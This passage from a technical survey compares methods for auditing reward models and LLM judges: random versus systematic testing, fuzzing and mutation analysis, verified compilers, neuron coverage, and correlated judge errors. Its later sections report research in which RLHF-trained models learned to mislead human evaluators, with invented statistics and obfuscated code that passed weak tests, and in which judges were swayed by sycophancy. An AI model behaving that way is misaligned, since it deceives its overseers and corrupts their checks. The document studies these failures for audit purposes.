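A small example shows how much the spread matters. Suppose a program has 1,000 possible inputs, ten of which fail, and the tester can run only ten tests.

| How the tester chooses the ten inputs | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 9.6% |
| One from each of ten equal classes, each with one failing input | 9.6% |
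| One from each of ten classes, one of which consists of exactly the ten failing inputs | 100% |
| One from each of nine classes of ten sound inputs, and one from a class of 910 that includes all ten failures | 1.1% |

Partition testing works best when every input in a class behaves alike. Triple spaces raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores on some topics and lowered them on others, so "responses with triple spaces" is not such a class. "Triple-spaced answers about conspiracy theories" would be a better class, but an auditor would have to know about the bias already to choose it.

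### How much more a systematic test can cost

Finding good classes takes work, and Böhme and Paul asked how much of that work is worthwhile. They compared random testing with an ideal systematic method that no real tester could match. This method divides the inputs into $k$ classes so that either every input in a class reveals the same error or none does. It then tests one input from each class, taking the classes in random order. Each of its tests takes $c$ times as long as a random one.

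Their measure of progress is confidence, written $x$, which here means the share of all inputs that lie in classes the tester has already tried. If the classes are equal in size, $n$ random tests leave about $e^{-n/k}$ of the inputs in untried classes, so reaching $x$ takes about $-k \ln(1 - x)$ tests. The systematic method needs only $xk$ tests, at a cost of $c$ each. The two methods break even when

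$$c = \frac{-\ln(1 - x)}{x}$$

which is about 2.6 at $x = 0.9$.

Unequal classes can slow random testing down, because it keeps hitting the large ones. Böhme and Paul prove that, whatever the sizes, random testing still reaches $x$ sooner on average once

$$c > \frac{1}{e\,x\,(1 - x)}$$

At $x = 0.9$, this is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds for systematic testing to have any chance of being faster overall.

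The bound also has a short proof. If a class contains a share $p$ of the inputs, the probability that random testing hasn't tried it after $n$ tests is at most $e^{-np}$. On average, the class therefore adds at most $p e^{-np}$ to the untried share. This is at most $1/(en)$ for any $p$, so all $k$ classes together add at most $k/(en)$. The systematic method reaches $x$ at time $n = cxk$. By then, random testing has on average left at most $1/(ecx)$ untried, which is less than $1 - x$ whenever $c$ exceeds the bound.

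Random testing often becomes the better method well before $c$ reaches that bound. At $x = 0.99$, the bound is 37, but in simulations with four different distributions of class size, the two methods broke even at a $c$ of about 7 or lower.

However, rare failures have little effect on confidence in this sense. A tester can reach 90% confidence without ever testing a class that contains one input in 100,000. Böhme and Paul also counted the errors found in a fixed time when most errors were in small classes. In their most uneven simulation, random testing found fewer than three of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. In the same time, systematic testing could find at least as many even if each test took up to 100 times as long as a random one.

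Several of the model's assumptions favour systematic testing. In practice, nobody knows the true classes, so systematic tests repeat some and miss others, and they usually take more effort as the easy cases run out. Other assumptions favour random testing. Real generators do not draw uniformly from all possible inputs, and a systematic tester who could start with the largest classes would gain confidence faster than one who takes them in random order. The model also requires that the set of inputs be finite and that any input that triggers an error trigger it every time.

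A tester can combine the two methods. Random testing finds new classes quickly at first and then slows down, while the ideal systematic method finds one every $c$ units of time. Böhme and Paul's hybrid starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when the expected wait for a new class exceeds $c$. If the classes are equal in size, it switches after random testing has tried a share $1 - 1/c$ of them, which is half when $c$ is 2 and 80% when $c$ is 5. The hybrid beat both methods in three of the four simulated distributions and did about as well as the better method in the most uneven one.

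### When a judge has to check every case

Böhme and Paul studied ordinary software, so applying their model to reward models is an inference and not one of their results. Let $g$ be the cost of generating and scoring a case, $j$ the cost of checking the score, and $a$ the extra work of choosing a systematic test. Both methods pay for generation and checking, so

$$c = \frac{g + j + a}{g + j} = 1 + \frac{a}{g + j}$$

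Checking for a crash takes almost no compute, which can leave $c$ large. A judge that needs a lot of compute adds the same amount to both methods and moves $c$ towards 1.

Suppose generating and scoring a response costs 0.1 cents, and a systematic test costs another 0.9 cents for working out where to look. With a free oracle, a systematic test costs 10 times as much as a random one ($c = 10$), and random testing reaches 90% confidence more cheaply. If the judge costs 2 cents per case, a random test costs 2.1 cents and a systematic one 3.0 cents, so $c$ falls to 1.4. This is below the break-even point even for equal classes, so the ideal systematic method is cheaper. A real audit gets this benefit only if its classes match the reward model's actual faults.

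Some property tests, such as the one for triple spaces, don't need a judge. Scoring both versions of a stored response would cost at most 0.2 cents here, less than a tenth of the cost of a random case with a judge. Random tests may be the more expensive option for a reward model, though they are usually cheaper in ordinary software.

Random tests take much less work if the judge doesn't have to see every case. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary and then read the ranking themselves. An auditor could also use a second reward model to pick out suspicious cases and send only those to the judge, but this could miss errors that both reward models share.

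An auditor can also use the hybrid approach, starting with random tests and then switching to targeted ones. In the earlier example, nine kinds of failure were each seen exactly once in 2,000 tests, so the auditor can expect to need about 222 more random tests to find another kind. At 2.1 cents each, those tests would cost about $4.67. It makes sense to switch once targeted tests can find a new kind for less.

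### What a passed property test shows

Suppose an auditor triples the spaces in 300 randomly chosen responses and none of the scores rises. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the share of such responses that would gain from triple spaces is 1%. This bound applies only to responses and prompts like those sampled, and it doesn't cover other changes such as double spaces or tabs. The test also doesn't show that the original scores were right.

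Testing many properties weakens the bounds. With 50 properties, an auditor who wants 95% confidence that all the bounds hold can allow each one only a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Each bound then rises from $3/n$ to about $6.9/n$, or 2.3% for 300 tests.

No similar formula covers faults outside the list. The rule of three works because the auditor draws cases at random from the population of interest, but nobody draws properties at random from all the faults a reward model might have. A reward model that passes 50 properties could fail the next one someone thinks of, and the 50 passes don't show how likely that is. Böhme and Paul similarly note that a program can pass tests that cover every branch of its code and still contain errors. Planting known biases, as Wang and colleagues did, can show how often a search misses faults, but only faults like the planted ones.

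### Bias-bounded judging

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a formal guarantee for LLM judges. The method changes a judge's reported scores so that measured biases can move them only slightly, rather than trying to remove the biases.

Let $D$ be a fixed batch of responses, and let $D'$ be the same batch after a random edit that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as reformatting one response. If $M(D)$ is the list of reported scores, the guarantee is

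$$\Pr\big[\, \lVert M(D) - M(D') \rVert > \tau \,\big] \le \delta$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the main experiments, τ is 0.5 and δ can be as low as 0.01. A random edit then moves the scores by more than half a point at most 1% of the time.

To achieve this, the evaluator makes many such edits and measures Δ, the root-mean-square change in the judge's scores, then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds a little random noise. The proof requires $\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$ to be less than τ after the shrinking, so with these settings Δ must then be below 0.035. If Δ is 0.5 points before the shrinking, the evaluator has to shrink the scores to about 7% of their original spread.

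Feuer and colleagues adapted the noise from differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data. Their proof limits how much noise can be added, but the guarantee would hold with none at all. For a benchmark of 500 questions, the maximum is a standard deviation of only about 0.014 points per score, so nearly all of the method's effect comes from the shrinking.

Shrinking scores reduces deserved differences as much as undeserved ones. Suppose response A deserves a 7 and response B an 8, but attractive formatting raises A to 9. After the evaluator shrinks the scores to a tenth of their distance from 5, B has 5.3, and the formatting raises A from 5.2 to 5.4. A moves by only 0.2 points, well within the limit, but still overtakes B. The method helps people who read too much into large score gaps, but is much less useful for best-of-N selection, where only the order counts.

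Feuer and colleagues tested four older judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto. They present the 61% to 99% correlation between the adjusted scores and the original rankings as evidence that the method keeps the useful signal, but the method also keeps whatever biases shaped those rankings. A comparison with human rankings would be more informative.

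They also acknowledge that the guarantee covers only one batch of responses and one way of generating edits, and that it doesn't make the judge accurate. It also assumes that the evaluator knows Δ exactly, but in practice the evaluator estimates it from a sample. If 2% of edits move a score by three points and the rest have no effect, a sample of 100 edits will include none of the edits that change the score 13% of the time. The evaluator would then see no reason to shrink the scores, and changes of more than half a point would be twice as common as the guarantee allows.

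The guarantee covers unknown biases only if their effects are no larger than those of the edits the evaluator measured, and nobody can check this for a bias until someone finds it. For example, an evaluator who reformatted responses with headings and bullet points, but never changed the spaces between words, could not tell whether the guarantee covered triple spaces.

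## Which bugs each method finds in ordinary software

A test that finds ten bugs may have missed five or five hundred others. Software engineers can estimate a test's recall, the share of bugs it finds, with a technique called mutation analysis. They make many small changes to a working program, run the test on each changed version, and count how many of the changes it detects.

### Planting faults in a program

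*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (Görz, Mathis and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that copies a message into a fixed block of memory only if the message is short enough. One planted fault reverses the comparison, so the program rejects short messages and copies long ones. Another raises the limit by 16 bytes. Almost any message can expose the first fault, but only a message over the original limit by 16 bytes or less can expose the second.

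To detect a planted fault, a test has to run the changed code, use an input for which the change alters the result, and include a check that fails when the result is wrong. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run, measures only the first of these, so a test suite could run every line of a program without checking any results.

Testers could use a program's past bugs instead, but *Mutation Analysis* points out that such collections are biased towards bugs that people already know how to detect. They can also make popular tools look worse than they are. If developers run the fuzzer AFL before every release, for example, the bugs it finds never reach users or enter the collection.

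Mutation analysis avoids this by applying every change on a list of types wherever it fits in the code. It assumes that tests good at detecting small faults are also good at detecting larger ones. To check how realistic their changes were, Görz and colleagues examined 100 recently reported security vulnerabilities. In 71 cases, one of their changes would have reintroduced the vulnerability. Some of those changes would also have broken other parts of the program, which could make them easier to detect than the original bug.

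Some planted faults don't change a program's results. For example, if a program looks for a stored answer before computing a new one, deleting the lookup makes the program slower but leaves its results the same. Earlier studies estimated that 10% to 23% of planted faults are of this kind.

### What fuzzers reach and what they notice

Görz and colleagues planted 141,278 faults in code from six open-source projects, including the file-transfer tool curl and an image encoder. They chose code that hadn't crashed in 48 hours of fuzzing, so that new crashes would come from the planted faults. They ran four widely used fuzzers: AFL, its successor AFL++, Honggfuzz and libFuzzer. Each fuzzer spent 48 hours generating inputs to reach as much of the original code as possible. They ran those inputs on the changed programs, then gave each fuzzer another hour on every group of faults that remained undetected.

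AFL++ did best.

| Result for AFL++ | Planted faults | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No input ran the changed code | 97,584 | 69% |
| An input ran it, but AFL++ detected nothing | 31,316 | 22% |
| AFL++ detected the fault | 12,378 | 9% |

AFL++ therefore never reached about three-quarters of the faults it missed, and it reached the other quarter without detecting them. Even if 23% of the planted faults were harmless, AFL++ would have detected only about 11% of the rest, so harmless faults can't explain the low detection rate.

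Reaching more code and detecting more failures are worth about the same to a fuzzer, and it needs both to find most faults. With the same inputs and a perfect oracle, AFL++ could have detected at most 31% of the faults. If it had reached all the code and still detected 28% of the faults it reached, it would have found 28%.

The 69% also depends on where the fuzzing starts. Two of the seven test targets use the same library for looking up internet addresses, with the same 4,822 planted faults. AFL++ reached 941 of these faults when it fuzzed the code that reads replies, but only 88 when it fuzzed the code that creates queries. Much of the code it missed was probably unreachable from the chosen starting point, however long the fuzzer ran.

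The researchers then examined 100 of the faults that another 24 hours of fuzzing had not detected. They judged that 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways unlikely to cause a crash, five might cause one, and 11 were harmless. More fuzzing would therefore have helped very little.

Other fuzzers would not have helped much either. AFL++ found 95% of what the four fuzzers found together, and all four relied on crashes, so they missed the same kind of bug, the kind that doesn't cause a crash.

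The researchers repeated the experiment with a better oracle, AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. The share of reached faults that AFL++ detected rose from 28% to 34%, but the share of all planted faults it detected rose only from 8.8% to 9.1%. The overall gain was small mainly because AFL++ reached barely half as much of the image encoder's changed code as before. The extra checks probably caused this drop by slowing AFL++ down. On the other targets, it detected about 21% more faults. Görz and colleagues conclude that fuzzing research has concentrated too much on coverage and has more to gain from better oracles.

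### What property tests find

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, Ravi and Coblenz (2025) studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis, a tool similar to QuickCheck. They planted faults in 40 of the programs and compared their property tests with their unit tests, which usually check one chosen example each. On average, a property test found about 50 times as many planted faults as a unit test.

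This comparison is per test. A property test tries many inputs and often takes more thought to write. Most projects also have far more unit tests than property tests. In a project with one property test and 50 average unit tests, the property test would find about as many faults as all the unit tests combined, ignoring overlap.

Ravi and Coblenz sorted the property tests into 12 types. Three were over 19 times more effective than the others: tests for exceptions (Python's run-time errors), tests of whether a collection includes an item, and tests of a result's type. A tester can write most of these without knowing the right answer in detail. Exception tests work much like a fuzzer's check for crashes.

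The ranking may partly reflect the kind of fault the researchers planted. A small random change to a Python program can easily make it raise an exception or return the wrong type of value, whereas a programmer who misunderstands a tax rule will write code that runs without errors and returns the wrong amount. The advantage of these three types might therefore be smaller for real bugs.

The researchers also varied the number of random inputs. Of the planted faults that the tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. This is a good reason to try many properties on a few inputs each before running any one of them for hours. But the 76% excludes faults that the tests never found, so it doesn't measure how many rare faults 20 inputs would miss.

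A correct property can miss a fault if no test input triggers the fault. *Etna* (Keles, Shi and colleagues, 2026) planted only faults that violated one of its properties, so every miss was due to the inputs. The Haskell experiments compared a simple input generator, which QuickCheck users can get automatically, with one written by hand for each type of input. To succeed, a generator had to expose the fault in all ten one-minute runs. The handwritten generators succeeded on all 167 combinations of fault and property, while the simple generator failed on 43.

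The simple generator had trouble when a property applied only to unusual inputs. One property concerned binary search trees, in which every value to the left of a node must be smaller than the node's and every value to the right must be larger. Few arbitrary trees meet this condition. Another tool in the study, which tries possible inputs in order, produced only about ten valid trees in its first thousand.

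Larger inputs can make a bug harder to find. In one faulty program, the delete function removed an item only if it was at the top of the tree. The property being tested was that deleting two items in either order should give the same result. This exposed the bug only if one of the items was at the top and the other moved there after the deletion, which happens less often in a big tree.

A harder experiment on computer security also included coverage-guided fuzzers. These could reach inputs that simple random generation almost never produced, but not reliably. In ten runs, they exposed about 30 of the faults at least once, but fewer than ten every time.

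Some code has no useful property to test. *Generating Property-Based Regression Tests from Source Code Semantics* (2026) evaluated a tool that generates properties from a program's code. On one benchmark, its properties detected planted faults in 328 of 504 Java classes. On another, the tool ended up with properties for only 2.8% of the functions, and they detected faults in 21 of 831 classes.

### Random programs against a verified compiler

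A study of C compilers, which translate C code into processor instructions, brought random testing and formal specification together. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the output of one compiler's version differed from the majority, that compiler was probably wrong.

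The comparison works only if every program has exactly one correct output. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it may choose among several options. Csmith's programs either avoid these behaviours or produce the same output whichever option the compiler chooses. So although nobody had to say which bugs to look for, the researchers had to know the specification very well.

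In three years, they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, a version of the popular compiler GCC mistranslated a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. Turning off optimisation, the stage that makes programs faster, didn't remove the problem. Of the 23 bugs that appeared with optimisation off, 12 were crashes and 11 produced wrong code, so a search only for crashes would have missed almost half of them.

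Csmith also provides evidence against relying on coverage. Adding random programs to the existing tests for GCC and LLVM, another major compiler, did not significantly increase the share of the compilers' code that the tests ran. The random programs still exposed bugs that the existing tests had missed, by running the same code in unusual combinations.

One of the compilers, CompCert, came with a computer-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. Yang and colleagues found three groups of bugs in it:

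- Six bugs produced wrong code without warning. All were in the front end, which reads the C program and which the proof did not cover. One made CompCert get the comparison −1 ≤ 0 wrong in certain expressions, apparently because it treated −1 as a large positive number.
- Two bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert could produce an instruction containing the number −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The description left out this limit because its writers assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers, which it did.
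- A handful of other bugs caused crashes.

Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, where the optimisation happens, although it found bugs in those stages of every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time had gone into testing CompCert, its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code bugs. This is strong evidence that the proof worked, but only for programs that Csmith could generate, which at the time excluded those with text strings, fractional numbers or recursion.

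The bug reports from random testing showed which part of CompCert most needed a specification, and the main developer responded partly by extending the proof to some of the number conversions in the front end.

### Bugs around verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Such systems are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or never. All three came with computer-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the systems' code, wrote tests, and fuzzed the network and file system around them.

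They found 16 bugs. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered, even though the researchers had searched for protocol bugs in particular.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make a tool accept an incorrect program |
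| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require that each request take effect exactly once |

Eight of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could crash a server, and the other three could cause wrong results without a crash. In Chapar, for example, a duplicated message could overwrite new data with old data. The proof assumed a reliable network, but the servers sent messages by a method that can duplicate or lose them. The five bugs in the tools and specifications weakened the guarantees but did not crash the servers or give wrong results directly.

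These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few for precise percentages. But the bugs in CompCert follow the same pattern. The proofs held for the code and conditions they covered, and the bugs arose where the surroundings did not behave as the proofs assumed. The interfaces in Fonseca and colleagues' study were usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing could concentrate on them. The researchers built a toolkit for this purpose, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Since they designed it after finding those bugs, this doesn't show how well it would work on a new system.

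### The pattern by type of bug

The studies suggest the following division between fuzzers that look for crashes and methods that rely on a specification.

| Type of bug | Fuzzing for crashes | Property tests and proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes and memory errors | Finds them with no description of the program, if the inputs reach them | Property tests also find many, and proofs can rule them out in the code they cover |
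| Wrong but plausible outputs | Misses nearly all of them | Find those that violate a stated property, if the inputs trigger them |
| Errors in the specification | Finds only those that lead to a crash | Miss them if the program follows the wrong specification |

The four fuzzers that Görz and colleagues tested had little chance of finding bugs that produce wrong but plausible outputs, while Csmith found many. Both kinds of tool generate inputs without a list of suspected faults, but Csmith did better because it compared outputs. This difference shows why it is important to separate the search, which generates inputs, from the oracle, which determines whether the outputs are wrong.

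A failed test can reveal an error in the specification rather than the program, as with Claessen and Hughes's mistaken law about reversing lists. If the program and the specification contain the same mistake, every test passes, and finding the mistake requires an outside check, such as a second implementation or a user's complaint.

### How far this carries over to learned objectives

A reward model almost never crashes. Nearly all its faults are wrong but plausible outputs, which ordinary fuzzers are worst at finding. The success of crash-based fuzzing is therefore little reason to expect hypothesis-free searches of reward models to succeed. Csmith is a better comparison because it also searched for wrong outputs without a hypothesis.

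But Csmith had two advantages. The C standard gives each Csmith test program one correct output, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which of two essays is better. The compilers' errors also seemed to be independent, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output. Reward models often share a base model or training data, so their errors are more likely to coincide, and a vote among them will probably be less reliable than Csmith's vote among compilers.

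Property tests carry over better because many of them compare outputs and don't need a crash. But Ravi and Coblenz's figures don't apply here. Exceptions and wrong types have no real counterpart in a reward model. Checking for them is more useful with an LLM judge, which can reply with a paragraph when the prompt asked for "A" or "B". Twenty inputs are also too few to test a property about an average. In the earlier example of a stock phrase at the end of a response, even 50 pairs gave an inconclusive result.

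The findings about input generators probably apply to reward models and LLM judges. A property about factual errors tests nothing if the sampled responses contain no facts, just as a property about valid trees tests little if the generator rarely produces them. Auditors should therefore report how many cases met a property's conditions, as well as how many passed.

Specification errors are probably more common for learned objectives than for compilers, since no standard defines a good response. The bugs around verified systems are also a reason to test the software that surrounds a reward model. For example, an audit might score plain text while the training system adds special markers around each message, so the audit's results might not hold in training.

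Mutation analysis itself is harder to transfer to reward models. It assumes that a faulty program is a small edit away from a correct one, which is reasonable for a programmer's slips. A reward model's faults come from training and may involve millions of weights, so changing one weight at random imitates them poorly. Auditors can instead plant biases in the scores, as Wang and colleagues did, or in the training data. But a person then has to choose which biases to plant, so the estimate of recall is subject to the human bias that mutation analysis was supposed to avoid.

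### Neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage

Fuzzers such as AFL use code coverage to guide their search. This doesn't work for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code for every input and changes only the values it computes. A few inputs can cover almost all the code, after which coverage can no longer guide the search.

*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. A set of tests covers a neuron if at least one input raises its activation above a chosen threshold $t$. For a network with the set of neurons $N$ and a test set $T$,

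$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons in } N \text{ with activation above } t \text{ for some input in } T}{\text{number of neurons in } N}$$

The full test set of 10,000 images covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks that recognise handwritten digits. The uncovered neurons seemed to leave room for further tests, as uncovered code does in an ordinary program.

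Neuron coverage depends heavily on the activation threshold the tester picks. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a test activates four of a network's six neurons above 0 but only one above 0.75. The test's coverage is 67% at the first threshold and 17% at the second.

Later researchers proposed finer measures. *TensorFuzz* (2018), which applied coverage-guided fuzzing to neural networks, describes one that divides each neuron's range of activations during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. Full coverage is harder to reach with finer measures, but this doesn't make them better at finding faults.

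*DeepXplore* and similar tools search for inputs that make a network fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this search, rather than high coverage, probably explains the faults these tools found.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether higher neuron coverage exposes more failures in eight image-recognition and driving models. They modified two standard attacks on neural networks to also seek higher coverage, and generated 2,095 test sets with more than 200,000 images in all. Only two of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and failures exposed, and 33 showed a negative one. Coverage was also negatively correlated with how natural the images were in 44 of 64 results. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, but don't conclude that it is useless.

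Reward models and LLM judges are built on transformers, so results from image models may not apply to them. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tested seven coverage measures on transformers, including Llama 2, BERT and T5. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set. Small changes such as "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model misclassify the texts in one version, while similar changes such as "How" to "Htow" left its answers correct in the other.

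Adding the texts that caused errors raised coverage. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, one set of them raised neuron coverage in Llama 2 from 37.1% to 41.7%. But averaged over the experiments, the texts that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the texts with harmless changes. So nearly all of the rise came from adding new texts, whether or not they exposed a fault.

Guiding the search with coverage produced 4.56% more inputs that fool the model according to the paper's abstract, and 3.35% more according to its introduction. Either gain is small for a method that has to record activations throughout a large network.

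The measures did better at detecting variety. Coverage rose as the texts became more diverse in 26 of 33 configurations, and as their categories became more balanced in 30 of 33. An auditor might therefore use neuron coverage to detect that a set of prompts is too narrow, but counting the topics and formats would be simpler and easier to interpret.

Ren and colleagues used old models, none of them a reward model, and averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. Averaging could hide a strong activation on a single odd token, which might matter for rare triggers. A better measure may exist, but there is no good evidence yet that any form of neuron coverage can do for a reward model what code coverage does for an ordinary fuzzer.

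## Failures that escape both methods

A reward model can pass a wide search and many property tests and still have serious faults. The judge that checks its scores may make the same mistakes, a failure may depend on an input that no search will include, or people may disagree about whether a score is wrong.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

Wang and colleagues' search keeps an attribute only if the reward model favours it and the judge doesn't. If the reward model and the judge both overrate answers that quote precise-looking statistics, the search discards the attribute as a reasonable preference, however large its effect. A property written into the specification could catch this, but only if someone already saw it as a fault.

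Reward models and LLM judges can both learn from people to favour agreement over correctness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies a bias in labellers' choices and proves that this bias predicts when a reward model trained on those choices will have this preference. A judge trained on similar choices may have it too.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models miss the same error in a simple setting, where each separately judges whether a claim is true. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

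$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and comparing the two models reveals none of these shared errors. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 lowers the share only to 8.2%, while cutting both error rates to 15% and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%.

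An auditor would probably gain more from a more accurate judge than from one in a different model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture. Gorbett and colleagues later tested whether pairing models from different families helps, using 15 open-weight models and probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. With one type of probe, these pairings lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

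Adding judges also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert the average error correlation $\bar\rho$ among $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, $n / (1 + (n-1)\bar\rho)$. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
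|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different developers, yet all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The mixed group provided much more independent evidence, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate.

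Wrong labels may account for some of this correlation. If 3% of the benchmark's labels were wrong, judges with independent error rates of 5% would each appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to correlate at about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and found that the correlation barely changed. But they report this for the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels have little effect on the correlation.

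Even a judge with a very different design can make the same errors as LLM judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares LLM judges with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Not all of these are clearly mistakes, though. On six of the seven test sets with graded scales, Jev and all the LLM judges gave lower marks on average than the human raters, who may have followed a more generous, unwritten convention.

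### Answers that convince people without being right

People make the final check in many audits, so a fault that also fools people is especially hard to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can produce such faults. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs.

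The reward for answers to the questions came from two reward models, one trained on votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and one on people's evaluations of arguments about similar passages. The reward for programs was for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, to imitate the human evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average in a pilot study. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

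| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, such as economic statistics. The programming model wrote code so tangled that evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they weren't trying less hard.

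When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem. Hurried readers can miss these errors, but oracles such as the benchmarks' answer keys and full sets of tests exposed them immediately. The models are now old and the time limits were short, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems or careful experts.

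Later tests support parts of this account. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to over 80%. It also increased all four kinds of misleading language that the study measured on one benchmark, including weasel words and unverified claims. The increase in misleading language doesn't directly show that people accepted more wrong answers.

LLM judges may have a similar weakness. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that language models were more likely to change their answers when a user's objection included more reasoning, even when the reasoning was wrong. Fuller objections also led to more corrections overall, so changing an answer in response to them isn't always a fault. But if a policy learns to write persuasive arguments for wrong answers, an LLM judge may accept them for the same reason people do.

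### A task that judges can barely do

On some tasks, a judge is too inaccurate to serve as an oracle. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked language models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Ten researchers had rated 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs that one researcher scored, with strong confidence, at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

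The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that researcher preferred 60% of the time. Other researchers would do so an estimated 77% of the time, based on scores that different people gave each proposal. On the 50 pairs that a single other researcher had rated in full, the two researchers agreed 83% of the time. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may not be better than the other models, but it trails the researchers by more than that.

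Models that do well on other tasks can still judge poorly here. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Suppose a reward model ranks 77 of 100 such pairs correctly, and a judge that is right 60% of the time checks the rankings. If their errors are independent, the judge will flag about 14 of the 23 wrong rankings and 31 of the 77 right ones. More than two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms, and it will miss about nine wrong rankings.

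Some of the models' errors on TASTE were systematic. Each proposal answered a question, such as why defences that pass benchmarks fail in practice. Baig and colleagues found that the models focused on how well a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. A reward model trained to score proposals might well have the same bias, and the judge would then approve its mistakes.

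A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had also used little effort. More effort did seem to help Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

### Triggers that tests cannot find

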